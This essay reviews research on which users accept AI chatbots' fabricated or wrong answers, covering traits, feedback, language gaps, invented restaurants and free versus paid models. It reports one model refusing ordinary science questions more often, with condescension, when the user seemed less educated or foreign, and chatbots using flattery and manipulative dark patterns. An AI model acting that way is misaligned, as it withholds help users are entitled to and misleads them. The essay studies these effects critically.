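People who rate their AI literacy highly may also be overconfident. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) measured how well people recognised AI-generated videos and how well they thought they had done. Those who reported more AI literacy did better at the task but overestimated themselves more, as did those who used generative AI more often. For example, someone who got 70% right but expected 85% would be both more skilled and more overconfident than someone who got 60% right and expected 65%.

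An overconfident person may see no need to check an answer, which could cancel out the benefit of greater skill. This is a guess about chatbots, because people spot fake videos using visual clues that a fabricated fact doesn't have.

Interviews and similar studies can suggest why knowledge of AI might or might not help, but not how often it does. One of Bouyzourn and Birch's four interviewees, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, had trusted ChatGPT for gathering information despite his technical training, until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist.

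Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied "dark patterns", ways a chatbot's replies can manipulate or deceive the user, whether or not the developer intended it. They showed 34 people a manipulative and a neutral reply in each of 11 scenarios. Participants readily noticed an overconfident tone or unfounded agreement. They often missed politeness, flattery and wordiness used to manipulate them, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Self-doubt, like overconfidence, may therefore make people vulnerable, though spotting manipulation differs from spotting a false statement. Participants could also compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, which ordinary users cannot do.

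### Personality and tolerance of hallucinations

Personality may make some people more tolerant of hallucinations. *I Can't Take This Anymore!* reports a survey of 331 American online workers about how acceptable they found hallucinations when using generative AI. Agreeable people were more tolerant (a standardised coefficient of 0.31) and conscientious people less so (−0.37). The links with openness and extraversion were too uncertain to rely on, and neuroticism made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other traits.

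Together, the traits explained 56% of the variation in tolerance, which is surprisingly high for personality. Participants rated both their personality and their tolerance in the same questionnaire, which can inflate such relationships, but the researchers found no sign of this when they checked.

Tolerating hallucinations is also different from believing them. A novelist who uses a chatbot for ideas may not mind its inventions and never mistake them for facts, while someone who finds hallucinations outrageous may still fail to recognise one. The result for conscientiousness fits the experiment with made-up AI predictions, in which conscientious people tended to believe the predictions less. But the evidence on agreeableness conflicts, since agreeable people were slightly less willing than others to accept political headlines.

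### Age

Findings on age are inconsistent, and few come from studies in which people could accept or reject a chatbot's answers. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, older participants were worse at recognising AI videos but did not rate their own performance correspondingly lower. This overconfidence remained after the researchers accounted for AI use and self-reported AI literacy. Zhan and colleagues found that age was one of several factors related to how people said they responded to misleading answers from ChatGPT.

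In other studies, age had no significant link with tolerance of hallucinations among the online workers, or with trust in Denecke and Gabarron's medical exchanges. Ryser and colleagues reviewed earlier research on trust in AI and describe the effects of both age and education as neutral or inconsistent.

The findings on age may be inconsistent partly because age is related to experience, education and AI use. The very experienced radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions were presumably older than the beginners, so age would have looked protective in that group. Among the public, older people may have had less practice with chatbots or fewer years of schooling, and either could make age look like a risk. Comparing people of different ages with similar experience, education and AI use would help to show whether age itself matters.

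But the unadjusted difference is also useful for finding vulnerable users. If older people accept more wrong answers only because they have less practice with AI, age would still help identify who needs protection, even though the remedy would be more practice.

Even if older people accept a larger share of wrong answers, younger people could come to more harm by asking far more questions, like the sceptical neighbour in the earlier example.

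Many of the samples are also too narrow to show much about age. The Edinburgh students were all under 36, and the lay people who judged moles averaged 33 years old, with a standard deviation of nine years. These results don't extend to a ten-year-old doing homework or an 80-year-old asking about medication, who may differ from working-age adults in what they know, how they use assistants and whom they can ask for a second opinion.

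### Ranking the four

The evidence is strongest for subject knowledge, because in experiments that planted wrong advice, people with more experience resisted it better. Trust comes second because it is strongly linked to following wrong advice, but the best experiments measured it after people had seen the advice. AI literacy is third. People who score higher on tests of AI knowledge tend to trust AI less, but none of these studies counted how many fabricated answers they accepted. The evidence is weakest for age, where results conflict and mostly concern outcomes other than accepting wrong answers.

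## How much depends on the situation rather than the person?

Whether users accept a wrong answer also depends on the situation, including whether anyone tells them that an earlier answer was wrong, how sure they felt beforehand, and how the assistant presents its answer. The strongest of these factors can affect acceptance much more than any personal trait in the same experiment. But people in the same situation still differ a good deal, particularly in whether they check anything at all.

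### Advisers with a bad record

In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues gave people 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered them again. The adviser was usually an OpenAI model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

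In the third and largest experiment, with 420 undergraduates, the fifth question was the one that each person had answered most confidently and correctly, so the adviser was always trying to talk them out of a right answer. Some participants learned after each question whether their new answer was correct. Some saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question:

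| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When people received feedback, they followed the adviser that had always been right 46 percentage points more often than the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed the one that had always been wrong 10 points more often, though this difference was not statistically significant.

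People who had seen feedback confirm the adviser's answers four times were much more likely to accept its first wrong answer (67%) than people who had received no feedback (38%). Most assistants are right most of the time, so accurate feedback could make their occasional fabrications more convincing.

In two smaller experiments, with 123 and 128 undergraduates, participants felt very unsure about the fifth question. With feedback, over 95% switched to the adviser's answer if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, 90%, 88% and 89% switched. These rates exaggerate how gullible people were, because about 40% would have switched by chance and the adviser was right about half the time on this question. Still, about nine in ten people switched without feedback, so few can have had a personality that made them immune.

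Participants who got feedback could tell that the always-wrong adviser was unreliable. They rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but most still followed it.

How sure people felt about a question made a large difference too. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI could talk 82% of people out of a right answer they were 50% confident in, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence varies from question to question, so the same person can be easier to mislead on some questions than on others. It is also a poor guide to the truth, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

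A fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers in a sample of 386 American adults with an average age of 37. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with a human in 65%. Both figures include conversations where they agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human 50%.

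The AI's advantage probably came more from what it wrote than from its being an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and contained far more mathematics. About half of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to an AI, and they were not significantly more likely to give in than the rest (51% against 47%).

Everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback, so all the evidence on what happens without it comes from undergraduates at one American university. The advisers were also trying to persuade, whereas an assistant that makes up a heating value normally isn't.

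### Giving up on "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues, whose film questions nearly always defeated their AI model, let participants decline to answer. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, access to the AI almost ended their willingness to do so. The table shows the share of questions on which people withheld an answer:

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
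| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no pay for accuracy | 17% | 1% |
| 2, with pay | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no pay for accuracy | 32% | 2% |
| 3, with pay | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no pay for accuracy | 35% | 1% |
| 4, with pay | 39% | 7% |

In the experiments before Experiment 4, people chose whether to consult the AI. In Experiment 4, its answer appeared automatically, as search summaries do, and the effect was much the same. The researchers measured confidence only in Experiment 2, where it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when people who were not paid for accuracy had access to the AI.

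In signal detection terms, the AI seems to have lowered almost everyone's threshold for committing to an answer. A gullible minority could not have produced these results, because each person was asked six questions, and where people withheld only 1% of answers, at least nine in ten never withheld any.

Paying people for correct answers and penalizing errors helped a little. In Experiment 3, it cut the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and people withheld slightly more answers. They should have withheld many more, because when paid and given AI, they got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong. At ten cents gained or lost per answer, they lost about 36 cents over six questions, while people without AI, who got 27% right and 32% wrong, lost about 3 cents.

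Because the AI was almost always wrong, the experiments can't show whether people would stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent with a more accurate assistant. If the assistant were usually right, it would often be sensible to give an answer instead of saying "I don't know".

### Explanations, sources and search results

The form of an answer matters as well. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight hard yes-or-no or two-choice questions and the answers of a fictitious assistant, half of them wrong. Each participant saw answers with and without an explanation and with and without links to sources. The sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are calculated from the acceptance rates, as before:

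| Answer came with | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Some sensitivities are negative because the study used questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers often sounded more plausible than the true ones. Explanations mainly lowered the threshold, making people readier to accept any answer. Sources mainly improved sensitivity, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. These sources were real and mostly accurate, but an assistant's sources aren't always.

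Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. A visible contradiction therefore helps people reject a wrong answer, but most missed or ignored it.

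In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 Americans to rate the accuracy of true, slightly wrong and badly wrong AI answers from 1 to 5, with or without search results. The badly wrong answers averaged 3.0 without search results and about 2.6 with them, whether the researchers supplied three results or people ran the search themselves. Ratings of the slightly wrong answers fell from 3.7 to 3.4, still above the middle of the scale, even though about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer. Only people who ran their own searches also rated the true answers higher.

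People with a high need for cognition gave the badly wrong answers lower ratings. They did no better than others on the slightly wrong ones, but they were more confident in all their ratings. A thoughtful person may therefore catch an obvious fabrication but miss a subtle one and feel just as sure of their judgment.

### Who checks, and when

The best evidence for lasting differences between people comes from an experiment in which they could easily check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot that was wrong on half of them and a button that opened a web search. With the participants' consent, a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

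Eighty-two people consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did so on some of the questions. In the study's statistical model, whether someone checked hardly depended on the question. By a rough calculation from that model, differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors did not explain. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check, although they rated their trust only after the task.

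But checking consistently for 20 minutes doesn't prove a lifelong habit. Someone may decide to look everything up at the start of a paid quiz, but not check an answer about a recipe that evening. The setting also affects how many people check. About 61% of participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source, compared with 32% in this one who never visited an ordinary website. The second group had a search button under every question, a small bonus for accuracy and software recording their visits.

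Participants who checked websites were no more accurate than those who didn't. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which search results conflict or mislead, so a habit of checking helped less than it would with a simple fact. Participants who consulted another AI tool were more accurate overall.

Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to agree with the warm version (odds ratio about 2.1, interval 1.1 to 3.9). Accuracy was not significantly lower with the warm version, so its style may partly have shifted people from other wrong options to the chatbot's wrong answer.

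Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's replies to 77 people, mostly students, and recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who let more errors through tended to skip the instructions, paste whole replies and keep returning to the chatbot. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. People who caught more errors read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

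Liu and colleagues sorted stretches of activity into these patterns, and the same person can read carefully for an hour, then paste without checking in the last five minutes before a deadline. The patterns might therefore show when a user is vulnerable, whatever their personality. The study can't show that the behaviour causes the errors, since people who already trust a reply have less reason to edit it.

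A customer asking an airline's chatbot about a refund is in a different situation, because the company appears to stand behind the answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to AI advisers backed by organisations and found few studies that examined them directly. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all of the 18 studies they tabulate measured reliance, but only six examined checking and two scepticism.

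It is hard to tell why someone accepted a wrong answer. A customer may never have doubted the chatbot, or may have doubted it and not known where to look. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content to see whether people are more suspicious of, say, policy terms or figures. It is also unknown whether a company's name on the chatbot makes people check less.

### Situations and traits on one scale

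Three of these experiments both measured a trait and changed the situation, so the two can be roughly compared. The table compares the effect of each change with the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring fifths of participants on the trait. If trait scores follow a bell curve, the average scores of those two groups are about 2.8 standard deviations apart.

| Experiment | Change in situation | Effect | Trait | Gap between top and bottom fifths |
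|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Adviser's record, with feedback | 46 points | Need for cognition | about 11 points |
| Nahar and colleagues | Search results, for badly wrong answers | about 0.4 on a five-point scale | Need for cognition | about 0.3 |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm instead of neutral chatbot | odds ratio of 2.1 | Trust in chatbots | odds ratio of about 7 |

The situation mattered about four times as much as the trait in one experiment, slightly more in another and much less in the third.

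The 11 points come from an estimate that each standard deviation of need for cognition lowered the AI's chance of persuading someone by 3.9 points. That link fell just short of statistical significance after correction for testing ten traits. At the top of the estimate's likely range, about 6.6 points, the gap between the top and bottom fifths would be 18 points, still far below 46. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the AI's persuasion.

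The results differ so much partly because the researchers changed the situation by such different amounts. An adviser that is wrong four times out of four, with immediate proof each time, is about as extreme as a bad record can be. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the difference between an adviser that was always right and one that was right half the time was 15 points, not much more than the 11 for need for cognition. Adding a few emojis is an even smaller change. Shaw and Nave's experiments also found that pay with feedback reduced acceptance of wrong answers far more clearly than removing time pressure did.

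A trait's estimated effect depends just as much on how varied the sample is. The need-for-cognition estimate comes from undergraduates averaging about 21 years old, who may be more alike than the general public. If the public varied twice as much in need for cognition, and each point on the questionnaire had the same effect, the gap between the fifths would be 22 points instead of 11. Short questionnaires also measure traits imprecisely, which makes the traits' effects look smaller, whereas an experimenter knows exactly who received feedback.

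One or two questionnaires also don't capture everything that differs between people. After accounting for trust, familiarity with AI and several other factors, Yazan and colleagues still found large differences in how often people agreed with wrong answers. In their model, if a typical participant accepted half of the wrong answers, someone one standard deviation more accepting would accept about 80% of them, and someone one standard deviation less accepting about 20%. Researchers have yet to identify what explains these remaining differences.

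### A trait or a state?

Vulnerability looks more like a state most people can enter than a trait of a minority. Ordinary participants accepted most of the wrong answers in several of these experiments, while similar people resisted far better when they felt sure of their own answer and had proof of the adviser's mistakes. Some people probably enter this state more easily or stay in it longer. The best evidence for this is the sharp split between people who always check and people who never do. Researchers would need to test the same people on different days, in both easy and difficult conditions, to find out how lasting that split is.

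The conditions that make most people vulnerable are normal when people use an assistant. They usually ask about things they don't know, they get a fluent answer within seconds, and nobody tells them afterwards whether it was true.

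## Do some users receive more wrong answers in the first place?

If two people are equally careful and accept the same share of the wrong answers they see, the one who sees more wrong answers can still be harmed more. An assistant's error rate depends on what a person asks, the language they ask it in and which model answers. It may also depend on how they write and on any information about them that the model is given or infers. The best-known study of that possibility found large effects in one model and small or erratic ones in two others. All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on the leading models of 2026.

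### Obscure subjects and mistaken questions

Language models learn facts less reliably when those facts appear rarely in their training text, and they tend to produce something plausible instead. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on such facts. Models that do well on standard bar exam questions often invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. They cover American holidays far better than those of sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia. In one study, open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's signs.

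A tenant who asks about a town's rent rules is therefore more likely to get a fabricated answer than one who asks about the national constitution. This doesn't always put disadvantaged people at greater risk, though. Specialists often ask about obscure topics, so a medieval historian may get more fabricated answers than a schoolchild.

Users can also get wrong answers because their questions contain mistakes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about news that the BBC had just published. Chatbots that got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions right got only 19% to 70% right when the researchers added a subtle false detail to the question. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. People who half-remember a story, or know little about its subject,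 presumably make more of these mistakes.

### Invented restaurants

People often ask about places near home, and models have much better information about some places than others. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) made nearly a million requests to five models for restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. On average, 31% of the suggestions matched no local restaurant in a database of real venues.

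Newer models invented fewer of the restaurants they suggested. The share fell from 35.2% with GPT-4o-mini to 24.3% with GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% to 23.5% between two generations of Google's Gemini Flash. These rates may be a little too high, because a real restaurant missing from the database would count as invented.

When Chen and colleagues pooled the results from all five models, they found more fabrications in neighbourhoods where fewer residents had degrees, and in those with fewer visitors and fewer online reviews. With these factors held equal, richer neighbourhoods also had more fabrications, perhaps because they have more small, exclusive places that leave few traces online. Errors seem to be more common where less has been written about a place, and the amount written is only loosely related to how well off the residents are.

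Web search significantly reduced GPT-6 Luna's fabrications in only two of the five cities, and the neighbourhoods with the most fabrications were largely the same with and without it (a correlation of 0.88).

### Hindi and Icelandic

The six chatbots in the news study did almost equally well in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, with 89% to 91% of answers right. They got only 79% right in Hindi, which was the worst language for all six. Even without GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest of the six, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi, compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages.

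Suppose an English speaker and a Hindi speaker each accept half of the wrong answers they get. At the error rates for all six chatbots, the English speaker would accept about four wrong answers per 100 questions and the Hindi speaker about ten, even though they are equally gullible.

The chatbots read and wrote Hindi well, so Suzgun and colleagues mostly blame the search step. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. An English source might put Indians at 10% to 12% of the world's merchant sailors where the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. The chatbots gave little or no sign that they had used a substitute source, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. Such answers aren't fabricated in the strict sense, because the figure came from a source, but the error is no easier for a reader to notice. The BBC's Hindi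 service also carries more local stories, which the chatbots did poorly on in every language, but this explains only part of the gap.

Models also seem to make up more in languages with less training text. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) compared five models that anyone can download in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Hallucination rates were higher in the less-resourced languages, particularly Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally did much better. Automatic detectors trained on artificial examples identified the hallucinations, and these detectors may work less well in Icelandic.

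### Users who say who they are

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. They used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

Researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3, both without a user biography and with each of several short biographies placed before the question. The biographies described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, an astrophysicist from Mumbai with imperfect English, a Texan with little schooling, and a Russian villager who fished and mended old cars.

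On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers. On SciQ, Claude and Llama 3 also did worse for some of these users, but GPT-4's small losses were not statistically significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for the user who was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

Another experiment used closely matched biographies, with the same hobbies and very similar wording, to isolate the effect of education. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

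| Model and test | No biography | Educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated American | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
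| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's accuracy on the science questions was one point lower for the educated Iranian and four points lower for the less educated American, but 26 points lower for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3's accuracy fell 21 points even for the educated American, so a lack of education can't explain its losses. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 did better with biographies than without.

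The results also changed with the wording of the biographies. With a separate set, Claude's accuracy on the science questions for less educated users was about 80% for Iranians, 84% for Chinese users and 92% for Americans. GPT-4 did lose accuracy this time, falling from 96% to between 93% and 94%, which means at least 50% more errors. When the users were doctoral students, neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3 differed much by country. Claude was a few percentage points less accurate for Iranian students, but it did better on TruthfulQA for Chinese students than with no biography.

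Claude lost some accuracy by refusing to answer. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, while the other two models' average refusal rates never exceeded 2%. When the less educated Russian user asked which bombs release much of their energy as heat, Claude said it would rather discuss fishing or folk music, but it answered the same question correctly when there was no biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of the refusals to less educated users.

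A refusal withholds information but doesn't mislead anyone. By a rough calculation from the five less educated foreign users with published scores, Claude's wrong answers rose from about 9.5% to about 13.5% of questions. Refusals therefore account for roughly two thirds of Claude's lost accuracy, and false answers increased much less than one would assume from the headline figures.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, about two years after Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 came out and three years after GPT-4 did. We can't infer from its results how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 treats less educated users from Iran.

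### Does a biography stand in for a person?

Few people describe themselves before asking an AI assistant a question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unusual and that the biographies they generated with a language model may be caricatures. The exam question after each biography was also in perfect English, so the experiment tested how models respond to a description of the user, not how they handle the user's own phrasing.

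Some of Claude's replies suggest that it played the character in the biography instead of answering him. When asked about the amniotic egg, it replied as a rural man with little schooling who could only guess. This is probably less likely to happen when a real person simply asks a question.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested the effects of a user's stated identity and dialect separately. The study asked two small, newer models to finish sentences from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, Singaporean or white man, while others gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English. Stating that the user was Black raised refusals and moved the answers further from the original text. Using the dialects lowered refusals to almost none and moved the answers slightly closer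 to the original.

So stating a user's identity can be a poor substitute for writing the way that user does. But similarity to a Wikipedia sentence is a weak measure of truth, and the test used the dialect in only one invented line of instruction. Badhe and colleagues cite a benchmark with a contrary result, in which models often failed reasoning problems in African American English that they could solve in standard English.

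Results for real people also differ by dialect. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, succeeded 49% of the time with speakers of standard American English aged 18 to 34 and 41% of the time with speakers of African American English in the same age range. Success rates with participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria fell in between, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. However, an agent can fail a task without stating anything false.

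The best evidence on non-native English concerns writing quality. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 downloadable models. They scored fluency on several four-point scales, including one for spelling and punctuation and one for how well the request developed its content. Each step up one of these scales raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. They estimate that going from the bottom to the top of the scale with the largest effect would improve the response about as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

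However, the requests were for essays, emails, stories and the like, and another language model graded the responses for overall quality. A clumsily worded request may well produce a duller email but no more false statements. An experiment on fabrication would need to collect factual questions from fluent and less fluent writers, in their own words, and count the false answers.

### What an assistant remembers or guesses

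Biographies may become more realistic as assistants store more information about their users. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry personal details from one conversation to the next, so a model may have access to the fact that someone left school early even if the user doesn't mention it again.

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which a model answered a factual question correctly on its own but incorrectly once it had the user's history. The researchers then had small models play students, who asked larger models, acting as teachers, about facts the students did not know. Students whose teacher had a user history ended up 10.5% less accurate on average. The models were small and old, and simulated students may not learn as people do, but the experiment shows how two people could ask the same question and get different errors.

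A model's information about a user may be false. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examines how models make up user attributes when building profiles. If a model wrongly concludes that an engineer is a beginner, any increase in wrong answers for beginners also affects the engineer, and a survey of users' real traits would not detect this.

An AI assistant can give different users different answers without any of them being wrong. When Chen and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of real restaurants, the models recommended more expensive ones to richer users, even when everyone stated the same budget.

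*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' answers differ between users, but did not check whether the answers were true. It asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating each request for 100 invented Americans, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, models averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. A model would get a perfect score for telling everyone the same falsehood, and would lose points for giving a farmer and a nurse different true facts. The benchmark can therefore show that people receive different information, but not that some of them receive more fabrications.

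### Free and paid models

Most people use free versions. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* cites OpenAI's figures of 900 million ChatGPT users and 50 million subscribers. If free versions make more errors, people who can't afford a subscription will see more of them.

The few direct comparisons disagree. *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination* (Koç, Ataş and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 197 exam-style questions in September 2025, and counted a question as right only if the model answered it correctly three times out of three. Google's free Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 11.7% of the questions, nearly three times the 4.1% rate of the paid Gemini 2.5 Pro.

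In the news study, by contrast, the lighter Gemini 3 Flash was wrong 4.4% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 6.3%. Flash may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, but web search probably also makes a model's own knowledge less important. The choice of company mattered more, as OpenAI's GPT-5 was wrong 15% of the time.

Even subscribers may get less accurate answers than published test scores imply. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same questions from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat pages and through the connection that software developers use. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower on the chat pages. All the accounts were on paid plans, so the size of any gap for free users is unknown.

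## Is the harm concentrated in identifiable groups?

Accepted errors are probably spread over nearly everyone who uses an assistant, although some users get more wrong answers than others and some accept more of those they get. Serious losses could be much more concentrated in a small group, because they are rare and depend on more than whether a user accepts a wrong answer, but no study seems to have measured who bears them.

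### One trait, two outcomes

Concentration is the share of all harm that falls on a given share of users. If the least able tenth of users suffered a tenth of the harm, the harm would not be concentrated among them. Harm can be spread almost this evenly even when a trait predicts vulnerability well.

Two figures from the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave can illustrate this. People who consulted a wrong chatbot adopted its answer 73% of the time, and each standard deviation of fluid intelligence multiplied the odds of doing so by 0.37. (Strictly, the 0.37 compares adopting the error with correcting it.) Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and that 73% is the rate for a user of average ability. For a user z standard deviations above average,

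odds of accepting a wrong answer = (0.73 ÷ 0.27) × 0.37^z

A user of average ability accepts 73% of wrong answers (odds of 2.7). The rate is 88% (odds of 7.3) for users one standard deviation below average and 50% (odds of 1.0) for those one standard deviation above. This is a large effect compared with most in this field. But users overall accept 70% of wrong answers and the least able tenth accept 94%, so that tenth accounts for only about 13% of accepted errors (0.1 × 94 ÷ 70). Even if they accepted every wrong answer, their share would be just 14%, because everyone else accepts so many.

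Now suppose that the outcome is a serious loss, such as a hospital stay, which happens to 2% of average users in a year. Ability reduces the odds by the same factor as before:

| | Accepting a wrong answer | Serious loss |
|---|---|---|
| User of average ability | 73% | 2% |
| User one standard deviation below average | 88% | 5% |
| Least able tenth, on average | 94% | 11% |
| All users, on average | 70% | 3.1% |
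| Share of the total falling on the least able tenth | 13% | 36% |

The same tenth now bears more than a third of the harm, because a low risk can multiply several times before it approaches 100%. Both columns are only illustrations. The 2% is invented, and nobody has shown that ability protects people from serious losses as much as it does from wrong answers to puzzles. But the columns do show that we can't tell from an odds ratio how concentrated the harm is unless we also know how common the outcome is.

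### Small disadvantages multiply

Acceptance is only one of the five links between a question and a loss. Suppose one group asks as many questions per person as everyone else but is 1.5 times worse off at each of the other four links. Its members get wrong answers 1.5 times as often, accept those answers 1.5 times as often, and so on. If the links are independent, the group suffers about five times (1.5⁴) as much harm per person. If it makes up a tenth of users, it bears 36% of the total harm. A group of the same size that is 1.5 times worse off at only two links suffers 2.25 times as much harm per person and bears 20% of the total.

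The evidence that groups really differ is much better for some links than for others:

| Link | Evidence of differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Number of questions asked | Good surveys of who uses AI, though few count questions |
| Chance that an answer is wrong | Clear differences by subject and language, much less on who is asking |
| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | Experiments, mostly with students and online workers |
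| Chance of acting on it | A few surveys, mostly about health |
| Size of the loss | Almost nothing |

Most evidence on how people act on an AI's answers is self-reported. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said they had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of what the AI told them. Only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of such information, so some people evidently act on answers they don't fully trust.

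Skipping a visit isn't necessarily harmful, since the advice may have been right and the visit unnecessary. Gallup's projection that 14 million adults skipped one looks too high. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a press release on the same survey, estimates that about 66 million Americans had ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million.

Young people seem less likely to check AI health advice with a doctor. In a poll from early 2026 by KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for advice on their physical health in the past year, and 21% had done so without following up with a doctor. So nearly 60% of the young users did not follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. This may be because their complaints were less serious.

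Nobody appears to have measured how the loss from a wrong answer varies with income, savings or access to other advice. A $200 loss from bad tax advice that one household can easily absorb may cause another to miss a rent payment. The closest evidence concerns people who have no doctor to correct the AI. In Gallup's survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with household incomes of $180,000 or more. That gap is far wider than the factor of 1.5 in the illustration, but it only concerns people's reasons for asking and doesn't show what happened to them afterwards.

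### Who uses AI

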